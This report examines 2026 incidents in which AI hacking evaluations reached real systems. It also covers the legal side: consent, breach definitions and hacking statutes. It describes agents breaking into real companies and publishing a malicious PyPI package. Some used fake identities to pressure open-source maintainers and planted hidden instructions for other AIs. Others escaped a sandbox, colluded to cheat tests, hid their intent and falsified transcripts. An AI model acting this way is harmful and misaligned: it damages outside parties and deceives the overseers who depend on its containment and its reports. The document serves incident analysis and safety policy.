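# When an AI Security Test Reaches Real Systems: Classification, Responsibility and Disclosure

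## How AI hacking tests work and how they can reach real systems

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for hacking ability before release by instructing them to break into computer systems set up for the purpose. In 2026, several of these tests reached live systems whose owners had not agreed to be tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that was told to attack a fictional company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. The model broke into the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its working data. Whether this was authorised testing, a security breach, or both affects who is responsible and who should be told.

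Such effects on systems, accounts or people outside the intended test environment are called evaluation spillover. The case above involves four roles. Anthropic trained the model and is the developer. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for security risks, built the test environment and is the evaluator. Anthropic commissioned Irregular's work, so it is also the customer. The company that the test reached is the affected party. The roles can be distributed differently in other cases. A developer that tests its own model on its own machines is also the evaluator and has no customer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, evaluates models from several developers.

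### What the tests measure

Developers measure a model's hacking ability to decide how much protection it needs before the public can use it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how a firm does this as part of its risk management. The firm maps how an attacker could use a model, designs tests around those uses, and adds safeguards where necessary. Underestimating the model's ability is a serious error because the developer will then release it with weak protections.

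A common test format is the capture-the-flag exercise, which comes from the training of human security staff. The participant must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that the flag is on another machine on the network, but does not say how to retrieve it. The company began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, and has since added other tests. Some of the newer tests have no fictional scenario. ExploitGym, for instance, consists of 898 tasks in which a model receives an input that triggers a software flaw and must develop it into a working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports the best results as 157 tasks solved by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 120 by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

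A cyber range is a simulated network built for testers to attack, and it allows longer operations. One of Irregular's scenarios tests whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and a single run can last hundreds of turns. Manual review cannot keep up with that volume. Ordinary monitoring software doesn't help much either, because it flags attacks, which are expected in the logs of a hacking test.

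Testers run a model through a harness, which consists of prompts, tools, machines and network settings, and is configured differently from a commercial product. Public models usually come with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block attempts at misuse. Testers often switch these off because they want to measure what the underlying model can do, and the results would otherwise partly reflect the filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives this reason and describes the practice as common in the field. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse, but kept their safety training, which is part of the model itself.

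Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did to the three organisations in its report. The tests ran without those safeguards, so protecting outsiders depended on the models' training and the isolation of the test environment. Anthropic writes that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### Permission to attack

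Human security testers also break into computer systems for a living, but unlike criminals, they have permission. In a penetration test, the owner of a system hires testers to attack it and consents in writing. The agreement sets the scope (which systems and actions the permission covers), the rules of engagement (how the testers work and whom they contact if something goes wrong) and the stop conditions (when they must stop). *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column in the security trade publication SC Media, lists the usual terms: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, a duty to notify if the tester finds production data (data from a system in real use), and arrangements for keeping and destroying evidence.

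Some owners also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy in advance, stating what testing they authorise outside researchers to do and what conduct they prohibit. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), an alert for company lawyers, recommends that every organisation have such a policy and notes that a researcher who accesses systems without authorisation may have committed a crime.

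Inside a cyber range, the evaluator controls the simulated machines and can authorise attacks on them, so anything a model does to them as instructed is red-team conduct, however destructive. That authority does not extend outside the range. Neither the developer nor the evaluator owns the affected party's servers, so a contract between the two cannot authorise a model to enter those servers. This is true even if a real server has the same name as a simulated one. An honest mistake may reduce the tester's blame, but it does not mean the affected party consented.

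Could an affected party have consented through a disclosure policy? In principle, yes, but the policy would have to permit what the model actually did. A policy for researchers who find a flaw and report it is unlikely to cover a model that extracts credentials and uses them to go further. Nor does an open door to the public settle the matter. GitHub, a platform on which programmers publish code, lets anyone register, and it still confirmed to UK AISI that some of what the agents did there in a July 2026 test violated its terms of service. (An agent is a model with tools that works through many steps on its own.)

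A single run can therefore include both authorised testing and unauthorised access. A model may spend hundreds of turns on permitted targets and then, in pursuit of the same flag, use the same methods to enter a system that nobody had the right to include in the test. Whether that access meets a legal definition of a breach depends on what happened to the system and its data.

### Three routes to spillover

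A test can reach outsiders' systems if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, if the evaluator opens one on purpose without setting clear limits, or if the model gets past the test's isolation.

In Irregular's case, Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The fictional target in the opening case also shared its name with a real company. Irregular normally checks for this, but it missed the real company's little-known domain. The instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models kept to those. In four of Anthropic's runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead.

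The prompt probably made things worse, because a model told it has no internet access has reason to treat whatever it can reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic's prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but a firm that runs thousands for each release could still have one. The SC Media column argues that penetration test contracts rely on the environment behaving as both sides expect, so even a well-drafted scope gives no protection when it doesn't.

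UK AISI, by contrast, deliberately opened the connection in its July test so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to OpenAI's 4 August notice about outside evaluators' tests of its models (OpenAI, 2026), the instructions identified the simulated networks as in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet. The institute meant the authorisation to end at the boundary of the range, but some agents went beyond it and targeted real people and organisations to try to solve the task.

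The agents already had internet access, and none broke out of its sandbox, the environment that separated it from the institute's other systems. A human tester would probably understand that access for downloading tools does not permit deceiving strangers, and rules of engagement would normally forbid it. UK AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. It also concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

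In OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, the network was supposed to be closed. According to *AI Safety* (2026), agents working on ExploitGym tasks exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that the isolated environment used, reached the internet, and then compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A check of the settings before the run could have caught Irregular's open connection, but it would not have been enough here because nobody had yet reported the flaw.

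These differences affect what needs fixing. Siddik, who reviewed the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, warns against merging them into one story, but he concludes from both that the test environment is part of the security boundary. He suggests that evaluators state the objective and scope, list every tool, credential and path out of the environment, test those paths before the run, preserve the records, and decide beforehand who pauses a test and who notifies others. This is one reviewer's proposal, based on preliminary accounts by the companies involved. However, careful penetration testers already do much of this, and the proposal adds the test environment to what they examine.

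### The argument over internet access

Attackers have a live connection, so testing a model without one may understate what it could do in their hands. The developer may then choose safeguards that are too weak. Irregular argues that controlled access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations". Its argument warrants some caution because the firm earns its money from such tests and was writing after its own failure, but UK AISI, a public body, set up its range for much the same reason.

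However, this claim is fairly narrow. "At times" leaves out many tests, and Anthropic reports that most of its cyber evaluations have no internet connection. Irregular's connection was supposed to be off, so its spillover did not result from a decision to make the test more realistic. In explaining their incidents, neither Irregular nor UK AISI gives a figure for how much a model's score falls without the internet.

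Some outsiders, who carry the risk without having had a say, disagree. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported criticism from parts of the security community that the companies had failed to design their sandboxes securely. In October 2026 a group of scientists went further in an open letter, which dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes at length. The letter had 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking to "initially default to air gapping" them (cutting them off from outside networks) until an international body has standardised safer ways to connect them.

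Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the call for international oversight. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, as *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports. The signatories also attribute some of the incidents to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If anything, poor engineering strengthens the case for physically disconnecting test environments. A physical air gap would have prevented both Irregular's accidental connection and UK AISI's deliberate one. A logical air gap, which relies on software to keep networks apart, could in principle still fail in the way OpenAI reported.

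Evaluators can also simulate the outside world along with the target. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues gave models hacking challenges with simulated bystanders, such as the volunteers who maintain public software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran 100 such scenarios on eight models. Six models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge's scope, but no real person was harmed.

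The method makes tests less realistic. When Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed UK AISI's July incident, they left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. Such awareness is mostly a problem for tests of what a model will choose to do. Tests of what a model can do have a different problem, because simulated responses from a computer can show which attack a model would attempt but are poor evidence that the attack would have worked.

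Three US agencies have since recommended giving agents limited network access. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), these include a strict allowlist, which lets an agent reach only approved destinations, and a monitored gateway through which all traffic passes. The agencies also advise that operators who use AI systems to attack their own control measures do so only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

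UK AISI is moving the same way. It is building finer network controls into its ranges and will require staff to justify internet access for a test. The institute said it needed the open connection so that agents could download tools, and an allowlist would meet that need because the tools can come from a short list of sites. An allowlist works less well when a model has to research its target across the open web, because nobody can list in advance the sites it will need. Designers of those tests still have to trade off realism against the safety of outsiders.

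## The 2026 incidents compared

Four AI developers have acknowledged that their models reached outsiders' systems during tests at Irregular in 2026. UK AISI and OpenAI have each reported a further case from tests they ran themselves. The evidence is uneven. For the case from OpenAI's own test, Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems and outside researchers examined OpenAI's records, so the accounts come from several parties with different interests. UK AISI is a public body reporting its own failure. The Irregular cases are known almost entirely from the developers' own accounts, and outsiders can't easily check those from Anthropic and OpenAI because neither company named the organisations affected.

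### Anthropic's models at Irregular

Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's environment, run with the prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access. Neither company knew the connection was open. The earliest incident dates from April.

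Four of the six runs, all with Claude Opus 4.7, reached the real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure, as well as the several hundred rows of working data. Anthropic considers this the most serious effect it found.

The second incident happened in a single run with Claude Mythos 5. The fictional company's setup instructions told new programmers to install a software package that did not exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of raising money for a phone number before it found another email provider. Anthropic thinks that a human participant would probably have realised by then that the registry was real.

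The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner for checking new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure, although it had no information about the company when it published the package. Anthropic describes no effects on the other 14 systems. PyPI's automated defences removed the package long before anyone at Anthropic or Irregular knew about it.

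In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target and looked for alternatives online. It scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's web application. Anthropic did not describe any effect beyond the break-in. None of the three incidents required an advanced attack, since the models got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

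### Other developers' models at Irregular

OpenAI's case closely resembles the first of Anthropic's. The model was told to find hidden information in a simulated environment and that it had no internet access. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited a basic flaw in the real website. According to OpenAI's August notice, the model also found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. Neither developer named the organisation, so outsiders cannot tell whether an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model broke into the same one. OpenAI also did not identify its model.

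Google's model entered the systems of three companies in May. In TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, says that the model used information from the open web to guess login details for sites that it took to be part of the exercise. The model also used a public collection of passwords. Google blames a bug in the test environment for the open connection. Adkins's statement does not cover the model's instructions or what it did inside the websites. Anthropic dates its first case to April, although TechRadar suggests that Google's may have been the earliest.

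The least is known about Meta's case. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) lists Meta among the developers whose models compromised real systems in Irregular's tests, and notes that Meta confirmed the firm's involvement. It gives no details of the prompt or the damage, and does not say whether the model stopped.

Irregular told Martin that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and later described Google's case in similar terms. That comparison concerns the fault in the test environment, but what the models did with the open connection ranged from guessing passwords to publishing malware. Irregular also said the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", which Martin finds hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the lengths Mythos 5 went to.

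There may be further cases. Martin reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular has since stated that it notified all the relevant developers in late July, and Google confirms that it heard from the firm then. Irregular therefore knew of at least one more case when it declined to answer.

The accounts also differ on who ran the tests, which matters for responsibility. Anthropic wrote the prompt and describes the runs as its own evaluations in a contractor's environment. OpenAI says Irregular ran the evaluation, and TechRadar reports the same about Google's case.

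### UK AISI's cyber range

UK AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. The instructions told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The agents had open internet access by design. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted scope. But agents also left the range in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

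UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The institute reported none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

These proportions do not establish general rates, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. One agent's decision to leave the range may therefore have made it easier for others to do so.

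In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, and it left hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. It reused an access token that another agent had left in public view, registered accounts with outside providers, and put attack code on a server open to the internet. According to OpenAI, whose account is based on what UK AISI told it, the setup did not work and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

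In its technical paper, UK AISI calls the attempts unsuccessful and says that, to the best of its knowledge, they caused no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its public summary is slightly less reassuring and acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. For instance, a member of the public opened suspicious code, but did so in an isolated environment built for the purpose. UK AISI concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. Some press accounts overstate the effect. Martin writes that the model "planted malicious code in a real software project", but according to UK AISI, the maintainer rejected the code.

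### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran this test itself, in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that nearly all the agents involved had started with ExploitGym tasks. The instructions told each agent to attack a piece of software only through one specified flaw, and warned that any other approach would fail the task. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

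After leaving the isolated environment, agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, using credentials they had found online and flaws in the company's software.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these later took part in the attack. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

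*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction starts two days before the date OpenAI gives for the break-in, probably because it includes a first stage in which the agents moved through other parties' infrastructure.

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories, read limited internal data and obtained credentials for other parts of the company's infrastructure. Some of the data belonged to users, including a private file that an agent took from one user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the damage more generally, listing a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had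 found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents used somebody's account at an unnamed storage service to keep stolen credentials and attack files. They also took over a program that a customer was running on the machines of Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. OpenAI found no effect on the storage service beyond the misuse of the account, and Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

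These sources are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later post-mortem. OpenAI also supplied the transcripts that the METR team examined, and could remove non-public information from the team's report. Because there was so much material, Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they warn that they could not rule out errors or deception in its analysis. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the researchers found only small tests of this technique.

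Even so, the basic facts of the intrusion are well supported. Hugging Face based its first account on its own records and published it before knowing whose agents had attacked it.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff first tried to investigate with commercial AI models, but those models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. They then ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own machines. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

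OpenAI took another week to discover its part in the intrusion. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's public announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. The activity was an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events at Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

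Warnings began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving each other notes on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Later that month, some agents reached the internet and used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but it was already an unauthorised use of outsiders' accounts. An internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access around that time.

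On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, applied fixes and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

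OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It adds that its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board in early July. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from June in which an agent discovers such a board, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. It is probably credible, because it reflects badly on the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether it is complete.

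UK AISI was faster. Its agents began acting outside the range on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. There was some luck in this, since the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and the agent triggered the alert only by using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub.

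The Irregular cases went unnoticed the longest, with about three months between Anthropic's earliest incident and its discovery. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face case, not because of an alarm. It found signs of internet access on the first day, stopped all its cyber evaluations, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. At the end of its post, Anthropic writes as if this were true of all three, although it was still trying to contact the third.

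Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and Google at around the same time. This sequence suggests that Anthropic's search of its old transcripts led to the discovery of the other Irregular cases. If so, those cases might have gone unnoticed for much longer without the attack on Hugging Face.

Containment was simpler for Irregular than for OpenAI. Irregular paused the evaluations involved and added safeguards to the test environment. OpenAI had to disable ExploitGym, rebuild compromised machines and shut down the family of research models behind the attack. It reported the shutdown complete by 23 July, but then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

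### What the models did when a target looked real

The records only partly support several developers' explanation that their models mistook real systems for part of the test.

In Anthropic's first incident, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company, but it did not stop in any of them. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise.

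Before it published its package, Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet. Early in the run, it reasoned that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. The model never reconsidered this conclusion, and when outside scanners began to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the test.

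The internal research model in the third incident also first assumed that everything it reached was simulated. Later it noticed that the machine it had compromised belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped unprompted, though only after going further than Anthropic would have liked.

The model that stopped was the newest of the three and Opus 4.7 was the oldest, which Anthropic calls "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately". Anthropic also warns against reading much into three isolated incidents. That warning deserves more weight than the pattern, because the models faced different scenarios and clues, and the newest one stopped in a single run. UK AISI's results don't fit a simple trend, since Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 but took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions there.

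Google's model stopped in all three instances, according to Adkins. TechRadar adds that it stopped once it had determined that it was outside the test environment, and contrasts this with other developers' models. Anthropic's research model also stopped, however, so the contrast is too strong. Both models stopped only after gaining access, which limited the intrusions but did not prevent them. The claim about Google's model relies on the company's own account. OpenAI has said that its model at Irregular mistook the real website for part of the simulation, but has not said whether the model realised this or stopped.

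In UK AISI's test, staff ended the activity. When somebody publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. This suggests that the agent knew it was dealing with real people, but it might have done the same if it thought it was playing a part in a simulation. UK AISI describes the evidence as mixed and cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions had real effects.

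Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation in the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks. The agents joined anyway because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat on the test and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to participate.

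The attack ended in two stages, neither of them because the agents reconsidered. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The researchers suspect that an outside process shut them down, but could not establish what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day. One of these attributed its loss of access to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait.

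| Case | Who ran the test | Instructions to the model | Internet access | Real systems reached and effect | Who detected it | Did the model stop? | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, four runs | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Capture the flag; a simulation with no internet | Unintended | Company sharing the target's name; credentials and several hundred database rows | Anthropic, in a later review | No | Anthropic's word |
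| Anthropic: Mythos 5, one run | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Same | Unintended | PyPI; malicious package ran on 15 systems, and the model entered a security company | Anthropic, in a later review | No; it concluded that it was in a simulation | Anthropic's word |
| Anthropic: internal research model, one run | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Same | Unintended | One company's web application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Anthropic, in a later review | Yes, after breaking in | Anthropic's word |
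| OpenAI: model not named | Irregular | Find hidden information in a simulation; no internet | Unintended | Website sharing the target's name; model used the site's credentials | Irregular, which told OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI's word, based on Irregular's investigation |
| Google: Gemini | Irregular | Capture the flag; details not stated | Unintended | Three companies' systems, entered with guessed credentials | Irregular, which told Google | Yes, in all three instances | Google's word, in TechRadar |
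| Meta: model not named | Irregular | Not stated | Unintended, by Irregular's account | Real system; effect not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Brief statements by Meta and Irregular, in Martin |
| UK AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 of 122 runs | UK AISI | Attack named simulated networks; no rules on using the internet | Intended | GitHub, an open-source project and real people; no known harm | UK AISI's security monitoring | No; staff ended the runs | UK AISI's word; GitHub confirmed breaches of its terms |
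| OpenAI and Hugging Face: internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, about 700 agents | OpenAI | Attack software through one specified flaw only | Unintended | Hugging Face's production systems; private data, code and credentials | Hugging Face; OpenAI found its own role a week later | Almost none did | Hugging Face, OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues |

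## When a test becomes a security breach

Several developers have explained that their models mistook real systems for part of an exercise. That mistake doesn't affect whether the other party suffered a security breach, though it matters in criminal law, where a prosecutor usually has to prove what somebody intended or knew.

### How the affected party classifies an intrusion

A security breach compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data without the owner's authority. An intruder compromises confidentiality by reading private data, integrity by altering data or software, and availability by keeping rightful users out. To classify an event, the affected party needs to know whether someone entitled to authorise the access had done so, and whether the access compromised any of these properties.

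Congress wrote a similar test into the law on federal agencies' information security. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, an event counts as an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" any of the same three properties in a system or the information it holds. An occurrence also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. This definition is broader than that of a security breach because it includes attacks that are about to succeed and rule violations that compromise nothing.

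The statute governs federal agencies, so it does not directly apply to a private company such as Hugging Face. However, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the same definition in its incident response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), which any organisation can follow. Security staff who use the guide examine adverse events, such as an alert about an unfamiliar login, and determine which are incidents. In their October 2026 practices, NIST and two other agencies contrasted this definition with a new one for AI systems, though a single event can meet both. The National Law Review explains that a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the new definition covers events in which an AI system is the source.

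The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a narrower term, "personal data breach", for cases that involve information about identifiable people. Article 4(12) defines it as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to that data. Unauthorised access is enough, even if the intruder copies nothing. The theft of a company's source code, however serious, falls outside the definition if it involves no personal data.

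None of these definitions depends on the intruder's motive. The American one depends on whether the intruder had lawful authority, and the European one expressly includes accidents. A practical reason for leaving out motive is that staff who respond to an intrusion often have to lock out the intruder and replace stolen credentials before they know who is responsible, as Hugging Face did.

The cause of an intrusion matters more to the tester, who has to fix it, than to the affected companies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which compared the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI cases in August, notes that Anthropic describes its own case as a failure of the environment, not an escape by the model. That may well be accurate, but the affected companies would have to replace the same credentials either way.

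The same run can also be a breach for one party but not for another. The security company whose credentials Mythos 5 took clearly suffered a breach. It is less clear whether the other 14 systems that ran the model's malicious package were breached, although running hostile code that the owner did not knowingly accept is arguably enough to compromise a system's integrity. That argument is weaker for a scanner whose owner built it to run suspicious packages in isolation.

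### What a prosecutor has to prove

The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, which protects practically any computer connected to the internet. Its UK counterpart is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under both laws, the offences most relevant to spillover require a particular state of mind as well as an act.

| Offence | Act | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
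| CFAA § 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information | Intent as to the access |
| CFAA § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that damage a computer | Knowledge as to the sending; intent as to the damage |
| CFAA § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intent as to the access; recklessness as to the damage |
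| CFAA § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent as to the access |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access to programs or data | Intent to gain access; knowledge that the access is unauthorised |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised; intent or recklessness as to impairing the computer or its data |

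The CFAA defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and does not mention confidentiality. An intruder who copies a database without changing it has therefore probably not caused damage under the statute, even though the copying compromised the database's confidentiality. A prosecutor would have to rely on § 1030(a)(2), which covers obtaining information.

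In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorised access. A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A person exceeds authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The court compared these limits to gates that are either up or down, but left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a contract or policy.

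The ruling concerned someone who used permitted access for a bad purpose. By the same reasoning, a good purpose presumably does not authorize access that is otherwise unauthorized, so a tester's wish to make AI safer would not entitle a model to log in with stolen credentials.

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so someone who releases a program to break into whatever it finds can commit the offence without choosing a victim. But that person must know that the intended access is unauthorised, and testers who believe their model can reach only simulated machines don't know this. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the intent required for section 1 appears to be absent in OpenAI's case.

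### Whose state of mind counts

In a typical hacking case, the person who chose the target also intended to access it, but in the 2026 incidents, models chose the real targets without any human knowing at the time. A prosecutor could look for intent in the model, the staff who ran the test, or their employer.

The model is the least promising of these. On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case about the AI shopping agent in Perplexity's browser. The agent entered users' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request, although Amazon had forbidden this. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges concluded that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, through the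 users' own machines. They lifted an order that had barred the agent from Amazon's website.

Commentators differ slightly on what the ruling means for a model's intent. The law firm ZwillGen reads it to mean that an AI agent cannot form the intent the CFAA requires. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, says that questions about AI intent were irrelevant to the case. On either reading, a prosecutor has to find a person or a company with the necessary state of mind.

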